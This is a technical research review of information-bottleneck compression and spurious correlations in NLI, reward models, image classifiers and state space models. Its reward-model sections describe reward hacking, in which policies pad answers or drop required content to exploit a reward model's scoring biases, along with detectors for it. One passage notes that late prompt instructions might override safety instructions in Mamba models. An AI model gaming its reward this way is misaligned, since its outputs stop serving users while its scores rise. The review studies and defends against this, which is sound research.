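Scores on HANS also vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS examples where the word-overlap rule fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and on subject-object swaps from 0% to 66%. The training data evidently do not determine which rule BERT learns, so the result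 depends on small random differences between runs.

Software and training time also affect HANS scores. Bhargava and colleagues got an average of 54% on HANS from BERT-base with one training program and 69% with another. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that training for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the usual three, significantly improves performance on HANS. The adapter results come from single runs, so the small gap for BERT-base means little, although gaps of 15 points in two other models are harder to dismiss. A convincing test of VIBERT on HANS would need many runs with and without the penalty, all using the same software and training time.

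Methods that use knowledge of the shortcut have improved scores on HANS. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), a simple model first learned to predict the label from word overlap. Training BERT with less weight on the examples that the simple model got right raised BERT's score from 62.4% to 69.2%. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports gains of up to 13.3 points from changing the training data. A compression penalty has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of the shortcut, but it has yet to show a comparable gain on this test.

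### Larger language models

Research on larger language models has so far produced more arguments about compression than direct tests. When developers fine-tune a model, they often penalise it when its output diverges from that of a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) interprets this penalty as an information bottleneck and argues that it encourages the model to ignore spurious features of a prompt, such as its exact wording.

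The comparison fails in an important way because a reference model's output depends on the prompt, whereas the prior in the variational bottleneck doesn't depend on the input. The penalty is zero when the fine-tuned model is identical to the reference, even if both respond strongly to the prompt's wording. So the penalty limits what fine-tuning changes. That may prevent a model from learning a new shortcut, but it also makes new stable features harder to learn and helps preserve any shortcut the reference model already uses.

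*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from preferences between answers. The training data contained planted spurious correlations and covered mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with complex contexts. DPO and KTO both keep the model close to a reference model, so these results offer little support for the idea that doing so protects against shortcuts in general.

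*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach to compression. It uses a few examples to find the neurons in one layer that contribute most to the model's predictions and treats them as candidates for removal because they may encode shortcuts. An information bottleneck would tend to keep these neurons if they helped predict the training labels.

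## Does compression stop reward models from rewarding length and flattery?

Compression makes reward models less sensitive to some spurious features, but not reliably. In the most direct experiment, a flattering phrase predicted the preferred answer in the training data but not in the test data. A compressed reward model lost 4.0 points of accuracy, while an ordinary one lost 11.4. But in mathematics, a language model got far fewer problems right after being trained against the same kind of compressed reward model. Even the smaller loss in the first experiment is puzzling, because the phrase was so informative in training that an ideal bottleneck would have kept it.

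### How a language model exploits its reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that gives each answer a score. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the one they prefer. Training minimises

−log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

where s is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 1 gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

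Developers then use reinforcement learning to train another language model, the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores higher. Suppose the reward model adds one point for every 100 words. If two answers in a training pair differ by 50 words, the longer one gets an extra half point. This often agrees with people's choices, since detailed answers tend to be both longer and better. But the policy can gain five points by adding 500 words of padding, so its training pushes it towards answers that are longer without being better. This is called reward hacking, and the training itself causes the distribution shift. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

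In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that score correlated strongly with length. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), reward models can also favour formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user over correctness.

If the reward model measures detail well, length may add nothing to its predictions, and a bottleneck can drop it. But Shen and colleagues suggest that annotators may themselves tend to favour longer answers. In that case the labels reflect a preference for length, and a representation sufficient for predicting the labels has to keep that preference.

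### InfoRM

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a variational bottleneck between the language model and the score. The model turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a noisy code of up to 128 numbers, and a small network g reads the score from the code. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(g(z_w) − g(z_l)) + β·[KL(p(z|x_w) ‖ r(z)) + KL(p(z|x_l) ‖ r(z))]

where w marks the preferred answer, l the rejected one, and r(z) is a standard normal prior.

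The loss comes from the goal of maximising I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z|Y), where X is the pair of answers, Z is the pair of codes and Y is which answer people preferred. As in the ordinary variational bottleneck, the divergence from the prior gives an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y), the information to be removed. The divergence has two terms here because the model draws the two codes separately. I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) plus the average log probability that the model gives to the correct ranking, and H(Y) doesn't depend on the model. Minimising the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the goal. The model can discard any fact about the prompt that adds the same amount to both scores, because the fact cancels out of the gap between them and storing it only increases the penalty.

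Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with a large reward model standing in for the human judges, so they could measure the true quality of the policy's answers throughout training. With an ordinary reward model, true quality eventually fell while the score kept rising, and the problem was worse when they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs. With InfoRM, true quality and the score both kept rising. Random labelling errors are close to a nuisance, so this test favours compression. It doesn't show what happens when the errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers.

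They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the answers. On prompts asking for help, the policy trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%. On summaries of online posts, it won 70.4% and lost 11.6%. Its lead on prompts asking for help was smaller against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a penalty on drift, where it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

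Miao and colleagues offer as evidence that InfoRM filters out length that policies trained with it wrote much shorter answers. If GPT-4 rates long answers higher, as many reward models do, then winning with shorter ones is more impressive. But average length is an indirect measure, because a reward model that favoured short answers, or one that changed the policy less, would also produce shorter answers. A direct test would lengthen an answer without changing its content and check whether the score changes.

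*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives somewhat more direct evidence for a related approach, which restricts the reward representation to a few active, non-negative features. Like an information penalty, this restriction limits what the score can depend on. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, which is designed so that superficial cues conflict with quality, the approach reduced the correlation between length and score and raised accuracy by 2.0 to 2.7 points.

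### Using the compressed code to detect exploitation

Miao and colleagues noticed that answers that exploited the reward model tended to have unusual codes. They used GPT-4 to pick out answers that were overcautious, off the point or repetitive, and most of these had codes far from those of answers written before reinforcement learning. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were a less reliable sign of exploitation.

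Their original detector groups the policy's answers into clusters and measures how far each cluster's centre is from the nearest answer of the starting model. It then adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size, to get an index. With an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of training on helpfulness prompts. They suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes.

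Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the index with the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's codes. This measures each direction in units of its usual spread. If the codes normally vary by 0.1 in one direction and by 2 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as 5 along the narrow direction and as 0.25 along the wide one. They flag an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers should be as far out, assuming a normal distribution. They also subtract γ·D from the reward during training, with γ setting the strength, so the policy earns less for unusual answers.

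The idea has a sound basis. InfoRM computes the score from the code, so any trick that raises the score must change the code. But the code could still stay within its usual range, and a genuinely better answer could also be an outlier.

In the 2025 experiments, policies trained with InfoRM beat those trained with an ordinary reward model on all four language models tested. But the distance penalty mattered. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, InfoRM without it did little better than an ordinary reward model with a penalty on drift, and sometimes did worse. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won and lost against the ordinary reward model with the drift penalty.

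| Language model | InfoRM: won / lost | InfoRM with distance penalty: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on these prompts with InfoRM alone. The compressed representation still contained features the policy could exploit, so training also needed a separate way to discourage the policy from exploiting them.

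On familiar data, InfoRM picked the preferred answer about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. On Reward Bench, a general benchmark, its accuracy was 3.8 points higher with Llama2 but only 1.2 points higher with Qwen2.5, the most accurate of the four base models. On RM-Bench it gained 0.4 to 1.2 points, which is little for a method meant to filter out superficial cues.

### A planted phrase

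Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, comparing InfoRM with their own method, CausalRM. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on the altered pairs. They had also trained the underlying language model to use the phrase often. In the test data, 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones began with the phrase, so it no longer indicated which answer was preferred.

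The table shows percent accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dialogue collection. The last column gives the average change, in points, on four other datasets. GoalRM, another reward model, learns its representation by contrasting good and bad answers.

| Reward model | Trained and tested without the phrase | Trained and tested with it | Change | Change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
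| Standard | 70.6 | 59.2 | −11.4 | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 71.1 | 62.2 | −8.9 | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

This is good evidence for InfoRM, especially because it comes from a team with no stake in InfoRM's success. InfoRM did about as well as two methods that were given the feature to ignore: ODIN (66.7%) and a method that penalises differences between groups of answers (67.1%).

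If the phrase was placed independently on the two answers, only one of them had it in 42% of test pairs. A model that always followed the phrase in those pairs, and otherwise judged content as well as before, would score 0.42 × 50% + 0.58 × 70.6% = 61.9%. The standard model scored lower, probably because it had also learned less about content, but the test can't separate this from reliance on the phrase.

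The phrase is also a weak stand-in for flattery because it is a fixed string of words in a fixed place. Real flattery may consist of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, which a reward model can recognise only by understanding the conversation, and none of these experiments tests that kind of flattery.

### Collapse in mathematics

Yang and colleagues also trained policies to solve math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over two familiar problem sets and five new ones.

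| Reward model used in training | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

Yang and colleagues traced InfoRM's collapse to solutions that broke off early or omitted the required boxed answer, so the grader couldn't read them. The scores may therefore understate the policy's remaining ability to solve the problems, but a reward model for mathematics should penalise a missing answer.

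InfoRM was almost as accurate as the standard model on familiar pairs, choosing the correct solution in 66.1% of them, compared with 67.9%. But when Yang and colleagues changed only a solution's final answer from correct to wrong, InfoRM's score fell in just 29.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. InfoRM had apparently learned to rank solutions largely by other features, which the policy could keep while dropping the answer.

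The comparison put InfoRM at a disadvantage. Its penalty had a weight of 0.1, while CausalRM's weight was 0.001, and CausalRM became less accurate when that weight reached 0.01. Yang and colleagues used the recommended weight for InfoRM, but Miao and colleagues had chosen it using dialogue about harmful requests. A smaller weight might have avoided the collapse.

The mathematics results also weaken the earlier evidence about length, because they show that a policy that writes shorter answers isn't necessarily free of length bias. In mathematics, the competing reward models tended to favour shorter solutions. Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.14 for a model equivalent to InfoRM and 0.03 for CausalRM. So InfoRM's score depended on length, which fits the policy's tendency to stop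 early.

In dialogue, the two teams' results agree better. With the language model Qwen3-Max as judge, CausalRM's policy beat the standard model's in 54.8% of comparisons on familiar prompts and lost 12.1%. Against InfoRM's policy, it won 45.5% and lost 16.9%, which suggests that InfoRM's policy was stronger than the standard model's. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, CausalRM's policy led both by almost the same margin, so InfoRM's advantage over the standard model is uncertain.

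### CausalRM's two codes

CausalRM extends InfoRM by splitting the representation in two. One code, with 128 numbers, is meant to hold the causes of human preference. The other, with 512, is meant to hold everything else, such as length and style. Training combines four parts:

1. The model reads the score only from the "causal" code, and the usual loss on pairs makes that code predictive.
2. A compression penalty applies to each code.
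3. A decoder reconstructs the language model's original vector from both codes together, so information left out of one has to go into the other.
4. An adversary tries to predict the preferred answer from the "non-causal" code. Training improves the adversary, but reverses its gradient before it reaches the rest of the model, which therefore learns to make the adversary fail.

In theory, this design separates predictive features from non-predictive ones, as an ordinary bottleneck does, but nothing in it separates stable features from spurious ones. The adversary removes information from the non-causal code if it predicts preference, and the planted phrase predicts preference very well in the training data. The adversary therefore removes the phrase from that code. The decoder still needs the phrase, so it most likely ends up in the code that determines the score.

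Yang and colleagues prove that a model can recover the causal part, up to a relabelling, but the theorem assumes much more than their training provides. The data must come from environments in which the spurious features vary enough, and the causal code must have the same distribution in all of them, but the training loss doesn't use environments. The theorem also assumes that spurious features add no information about preference once the causal ones are known. The planted phrase breaks this assumption because the researchers placed it according to which answer had won, regardless of the answers' content.

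A penalty could instead target information about a specific feature, such as the length of the answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an upper bound on mutual information that could be used for this. The bound compares how well a network predicts one variable from another when the two are correctly matched and when they are shuffled. Minimising the bound between the representation and answer length would discourage the model from storing length. But someone has to identify length as a problem in advance, which CausalRM is designed to avoid.

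### Why did compression reduce reliance on the phrase?

If the design can't identify the phrase as spurious, its success needs another explanation, and so does InfoRM's. In 64% of the altered training pairs, only the preferred answer has the phrase, and in 4% only the rejected one does. A model that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right 80% of the time. The standard model was right 70.6% of the time from content alone. The phrase carries about 0.46 bits of information about which answer won, while a prediction that is right 70.6% of the time carries about 0.13. Because the phrase also adds information that the content lacks, a sufficient representation has to keep it, and stronger compression should remove the content first.

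One possible explanation is that noise keeps the model learning. In a standard reward model, the phrase may stall the learning of content, as the shortcut does in the network LaBonte and Muthukumar studied. Noise in the code limits how confident the model can become, so pairs that the phrase makes easy keep producing larger updates. This would fit the standard model's unexpectedly low score, but nobody has tested it here.

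The phrase may also be weakly represented in the vector that the bottleneck receives, because CausalRM takes this vector from the last token of the answer and the phrase comes at the beginning. A weak signal can be lost in the noise even if it is informative, unless training amplifies it, and the reward models were trained for only one pass through the data. However, the underlying language model had been trained to use the phrase, which may have made it easy to detect.

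The benefit may instead have little to do with the information penalty. InfoRM also adds layers and a narrow code, and on small text tasks similar layers provided much of the improvement without any penalty. Yang and colleagues didn't test InfoRM without its penalty. Their closest test removed CausalRM's penalty on the code that determines the score. Accuracy barely changed on familiar data with the planted phrase, from 70.6% to 70.1%, but fell from 61.2% to 57.1% on other datasets. Removing the penalty on the other code instead, which the score never uses directly, lowered accuracy on familiar data more, to 63.9%. Removing both lowered it to 46.0%, worse than guessing, so the penalties may help partly by keeping training stable.

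Their test of CausalRM without the split doesn't settle the question either. Its results are identical to InfoRM's, which suggests they reused the InfoRM run. If so, the models with and without the split differ a hundredfold in penalty weight as well as in design.

A cleaner experiment would train InfoRM at several penalty weights, including zero, with the noise held fixed. Adding the phrase to otherwise unchanged answers would then show how much each model's score depends on it. Training a classifier to detect the phrase from the codes would show whether they still encode it.

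## Can compression remove something the model later needs?

Yes, because a minimal representation leaves out by design any feature that doesn't improve predictions in training, and that feature may be the only one that still works after conditions change. Several researchers therefore argue that robust models need richer representations. Most of their evidence comes from images, and much of it concerns new tasks, which minimal representations aren't designed for. Extra features also help only if something indicates when the model should rely on them.

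### A spare sensor

Suppose the pulse monitor has two sensors. The wrist sensor reads the pulse correctly, and its reading matches the outcome on 80% of nights, as before. A chest sensor picks up the same pulse but misreads it at random on 5% of nights, so its reading matches the outcome on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of nights. Storing both readings takes 1.29 bits, and storing the wrist reading alone takes 1 bit. Both options give the model 0.28 bits of information about illness, so an ideal bottleneck drops the chest reading at any β above zero.

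Then the wrist sensor breaks and returns random readings, so the compressed monitor is right on 50% of nights. A model that had kept both readings could reach 77%, but only by switching to the chest sensor. If it kept following the wrist sensor, which always gave the best guess in training, it would also score 50%. The chest reading becomes useful if someone retrains the final rule or the model can recognise a broken sensor.

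Strict redundancy is the worst case. If the sensors made independent mistakes, each would provide some information the other lacked, and compression with a small enough β would keep both.

### Why redundant features disappear

Zhang and Bottou (2022) argue in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that ordinary training can also lose the spare sensor. Many features appear during training, and those that improve the predictions tend to stay. If other features already cover what a feature contributes, keeping it doesn't improve the predictions, and weight decay tends to erase it. Zhang and Bottou measure a feature's value by how much it helps a linear classifier. They consider mutual information a poor measure because a copy of the input maximises it without putting the information into a usable form.

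In one experiment, a network learned to sort small photographs into ten categories. Weight decay raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%. A linear classifier then learned a different task, with 100 categories, from the frozen network's features. It reached 29.2% accuracy when the network had been trained with weight decay and 49.7% when it had been trained without it. In the opposite direction, from 100 categories to ten, the gap was only three points (75.9% against 78.9%).

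In a larger experiment, they trained ten networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds, then joined the networks' features into one list. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. For iNaturalist, they kept the features fixed and trained only a new linear classifier.

| Features from | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
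|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 |
| One much wider network | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 |
| Ten separate networks | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 |

The wide network and the ten joined networks perform equally well on the original task, but the joined features transfer far better, so each run evidently learned features that the others lacked. Joining five snapshots from a single run also helped with learning new categories from a few examples, which suggests that a network can learn useful features during training and later lose them.

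Recognising new species is a new task. A test closer to robustness used tissue images from five hospitals and kept the same task, detecting tumours, but tested on a new hospital. Accuracy was 66.6% when starting from one ordinary network and 76.5% when starting from 20 joined networks. The standard deviation between runs also fell from 9.8 points to 0.5, so part of the gain may come from averaging out unlucky runs.

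None of these networks had an information penalty, so the evidence against compression is indirect. During long training, a network's representations of images from the same class bunch together. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two stages of one small network. The more tightly bunched stage transferred worse to eight other image datasets, with an average error of 63.5% against 52.6% for the looser stage, but it was better at detecting unfamiliar images, with an error of 83.2% against 90.9%.

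### When the content changes and the output doesn't

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse of an ordinary attack on a classifier. The image is changed to show something else, but the classifier's output stays the same. They call this excessive invariance.

To demonstrate this, they built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. The first numbers in the list (ten for handwritten digits, 1,000 for ImageNet) are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They used a gradient search to produce similar images for an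 ordinary network.

The usual training loss allows this because it only asks for enough information to fit the labels. Let Z_s be the scores and Z_n the numbers the classifier ignores. An invertible network loses nothing, so

I(X;Y) = I(Z_s;Y) + I(Z_n;Y|Z_s)

Training raises the first term. Once that term equals I(X;Y), the second term is zero and the loss can't improve further, even if Z_n could also predict the label on its own. If a single pixel is enough to identify the digit in an image, the scores can depend on that pixel and not on the digit's shape.

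Jacobsen and colleagues tested this case by adding a pixel whose position encoded the digit. A standard network made no errors in training, but it misread 73.8% of the digits after they removed the pixel. In another version, each digit had its own background texture in training, and the error rate reached 87.8% when they paired textures and digits at random.

The remedy does almost the opposite of a bottleneck. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from Z_n, while the network is trained to make that prediction fail. This pushes all information about the label into the scores, including redundant information. For the same invertible network, this training reduced the error from 57.1% to 34.7% on images without the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% on images with random textures. These error rates are still high, but the reductions show that making the scores depend on redundant features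 can help.

Defences against small changes can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more vulnerable to changes in image content than classifiers without this training.

### Retraining the last layer

In an invertible network, the ignored information is still there. Ordinary networks can't guarantee this, but they often keep more than they use, and that makes a cheap repair possible. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proceed as follows:

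1. They train a network in the usual way on data with a shortcut.
2. They discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. They train a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.

The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the combination where it did worst. The image models are convolutional networks, and the text models are versions of BERT.

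| Dataset | Data | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | images | background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | images | sex, when predicting hair colour | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | text | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | text | mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 |

The largest gain is on images, but the method clearly helps on text too. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds whose backgrounds always matched the label. It was right only 38.4% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, perhaps with help from its earlier training on ImageNet.

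Retraining the last layer on balanced data fails if the representation no longer contains the stable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a simple digit above a car or truck, and when the digit always matched the label, a new last layer couldn't reliably recover the vehicle. Compression can cause the same problem if it removes the stable feature before the last layer is retrained. The remaining spurious feature carries no information about the label in balanced data, so the new last layer can do no better than chance.

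*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) explains why ordinary networks can often be repaired after training. Training leads to a minimal sufficient representation only under idealised conditions, and a network with many spare parameters and little regularisation may retain extra information that a repair can use. A compression penalty encourages the network to discard that information.

Retraining also needs the right data. Earlier work had found that it helped even when the new data came from the same unbalanced source, which would mean almost no extra work. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the benefit mainly to a better balance between groups in the new data. They found no improvement when the balance was the same as in training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness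 to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

Another method works without knowing what the shortcut is. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) rescale a frozen representation so that all its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then fit the last layer. This addresses the problem Puli and colleagues found, where a model relies on a shortcut because the shortcut feature is large and so needs little weight. Whitening amplifies low-variance directions, whereas a penalty on variance shrinks all directions. Whitening improved robustness on standard benchmarks, but it can also amplify noise, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the variances they estimate before rescaling. Rescaling also cannot recover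 a feature that the network has deleted.

### Putting a spurious feature to use

A spurious feature can still be useful if the model can learn how it relates to the label in the new setting. On the reversed coloured digits, shape alone gives 75% accuracy, but colour gives 90% if the model reverses the association it learned in training. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such features without any labels from the new setting.

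A classifier that uses only the stable feature first assigns provisional labels to the new data, drawing each one at random according to its own probabilities. A second classifier learns to predict these labels from the spurious feature. Since the provisional labels contain errors, the method corrects the result:

P(Y=1|U) = (P(Ŷ=1|U) + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

Here U is the spurious feature, Ŷ is the provisional label, and a₀ and a₁ are the shares of true 0s and 1s that get the correct provisional label. The method estimates a₀ and a₁ from the stable classifier's probabilities. If shape predicts the true label 75% of the time, a provisional label is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Suppose 40% of red digits get the provisional label 1. The corrected share of 1s among red digits is (0.4 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 10%, so red now indicates 0, regardless of what it indicated in training.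 Finally, the method combines the evidence from shape and colour.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, their method gives the best possible classifier under three conditions. The stable feature must keep its relation to the label and predict the label better than chance, and the two features must be independent given the label. On the coloured digits, ordinary training scored 27.9%, IRM 69.7% and their method 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test data. Their method still reached 88.6% on an artificial dataset that broke the independence condition.

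Gains on real images were smaller. When the new setting was sketches, adaptation raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%. On the hospital images that Zhang and Bottou used, Eastwood and colleagues found that all methods performed similarly when properly tuned. The method also needs a reliable stable classifier, and a bottleneck that keeps only colour can't provide one.

*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) also acts at test time but takes the opposite approach. The method alters each new example in ways that should preserve its meaning, finds the directions in which the representation shifts, and removes the components along them. So even someone who wants to discard features can wait until the new data arrive.

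### State space models forget with distance

A recurrent model has to discard information as it processes a sequence, before the rest of the sequence is available. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai et al., 2025) proves that in a state space layer whose decay factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, an input's influence on later outputs shrinks at least exponentially with distance. The theorem covers Mamba, although Mamba's gates can slow the decay.

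This recency bias makes a model sensitive to noise near the end of its input. Wang, Cai and colleagues gave several models small photographs as sequences of 1,024 pixels, with the first or last 32 pixels replaced by noise. The table shows the models' percent accuracy at sorting the photographs into ten classes.

| Model | No noise | Noise in first 32 pixels | Noise in last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
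| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| H3, an older state space model | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

Noise in 3% of the pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance, but only when the noise was at the end of the sequence. H3's accuracy fell much less, so the effect depends on the design, and the transformer was more sensitive to noise at the beginning. Wang, Cai and colleagues infer that instructions at the end of a prompt could override earlier safety instructions in a Mamba-based language model. That is plausible, but their attacks were all on images. On text, they tested retrieval. A 7-billion-parameter Mamba model found a planted statement more reliably when it was near the end of a document, while position made little difference to a comparable transformer.

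Forgetting by distance can be useful, because it keeps the computation stable over long inputs and language mostly depends on recent context. Models can also avoid it. *Sessa* (2026) shows that Mamba forgets exponentially when it can't freeze its state by holding its step size near zero over long stretches. Wang, Cai and colleagues instead fixed one decay factor at 1, so that part of the state never fades, and another at 0. With 256 pairs to remember, this raised the recall of a four-layer Mamba from 33.5% to 81.6%. They didn't report whether it also helps against noise.

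Limited memory doesn't fully explain the forgetting. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. The models needed to store only one entry, yet accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

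Yarden and colleagues traced the failure to the gates. Without the marker, a token's representation took about ten layers to show clearly that the token belonged to the right entry, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. By then, many of the layers most important for storing the number had already processed it. When the researchers copied the gate values for the ten digits from a run with the marker into one without it, accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the marker, so the models could have stored the number if the gates had reflected its relevance sooner.

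### One task and an adjustable penalty

Supporters of compression can fairly reply that a minimal representation is meant for one fixed task, while much of the evidence for rich features comes from new tasks. A model that only has to detect illness has no need to recognise plants. However, *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that a representation can become inadequate when only the measure of success changes. If a monitor only has to indicate whether illness is more likely than not, its minimal representation can merge nights with a 51% risk and nights with a 99% risk. If a doctor later wants probabilities and both kinds of night are equally common, the best available forecast for each is 75%. Merging them increases the average log loss by 0.27 bits per night, which is exactly the information about illness that the representation discarded.

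A second reply is that engineers can tune the penalty. Forecasting error on some datasets falls and then rises as λ grows, so a moderate value can avoid the worst losses. Engineers could also store a fuller representation and decide later how much to compress it. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) proves that if the representation is sufficient, compressing it at any β works as well as compressing the original input.

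But tuning β doesn't protect the spare sensor, because an ideal bottleneck drops it at every β above zero. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) counts this removal of redundant factors as a benefit, which is true when the redundant factor is a shortcut. The watch that a clinic assigns by pulse and the chest sensor that measures the pulse are both noisy copies of the wrist reading, so nothing in the training distribution shows that the watch will become useless and the chest sensor indispensable.

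The choice therefore depends on what one expects to change. Compression is safe if the features the model keeps will remain measurable and keep their relation to the target. Keeping redundant features helps if at least one of them still predicts the target after the shift and engineers can identify it from new data. That is a reasonable expectation for a hospital system that engineers recalibrate every month. In a watch that gets no updates after it is sold, extra features may only make the model more sensitive to noise.

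## What must be added so that compression removes the harmful features?

Compression needs outside information about which features will stay reliable, because the pooled training data can't supply it. The most useful source so far is labelled training environments where the spurious relation varies in strength. Knowledge of causes, assumptions about how a representation is divided, and specially collected data can also help. Each remedy depends on conditions that are easy to miss, and several published gains on shortcuts planted in the data only raise a model's performance to chance.

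### Several environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing data from different environments instead of pooling it. In the paper's example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies, but pooling the photographs hides that difference.

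Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. For the usual losses, this means that the average target for a given value of the representation is the same in all of those environments.

They illustrate the idea with a regression problem. The target Y is a cause X₁ plus noise, and a second input X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. In one environment, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, and the best predictor puts a weight of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂. In another environment, where both variances are 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. A model trained in the ordinary way would therefore rely almost entirely on X₂, and its predictions could be very wrong if something other than Y changed X₂. The only useful rule that stays the same across environments is to predict Y from X₁ alone, with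 a weight of 1.

Imposing the condition exactly would require solving one optimisation problem inside another, so in practice IRM minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here R_e is the prediction error in environment e, Φ is the model's output and w is a number that multiplies it. If slightly larger or smaller outputs would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero and the penalty applies.

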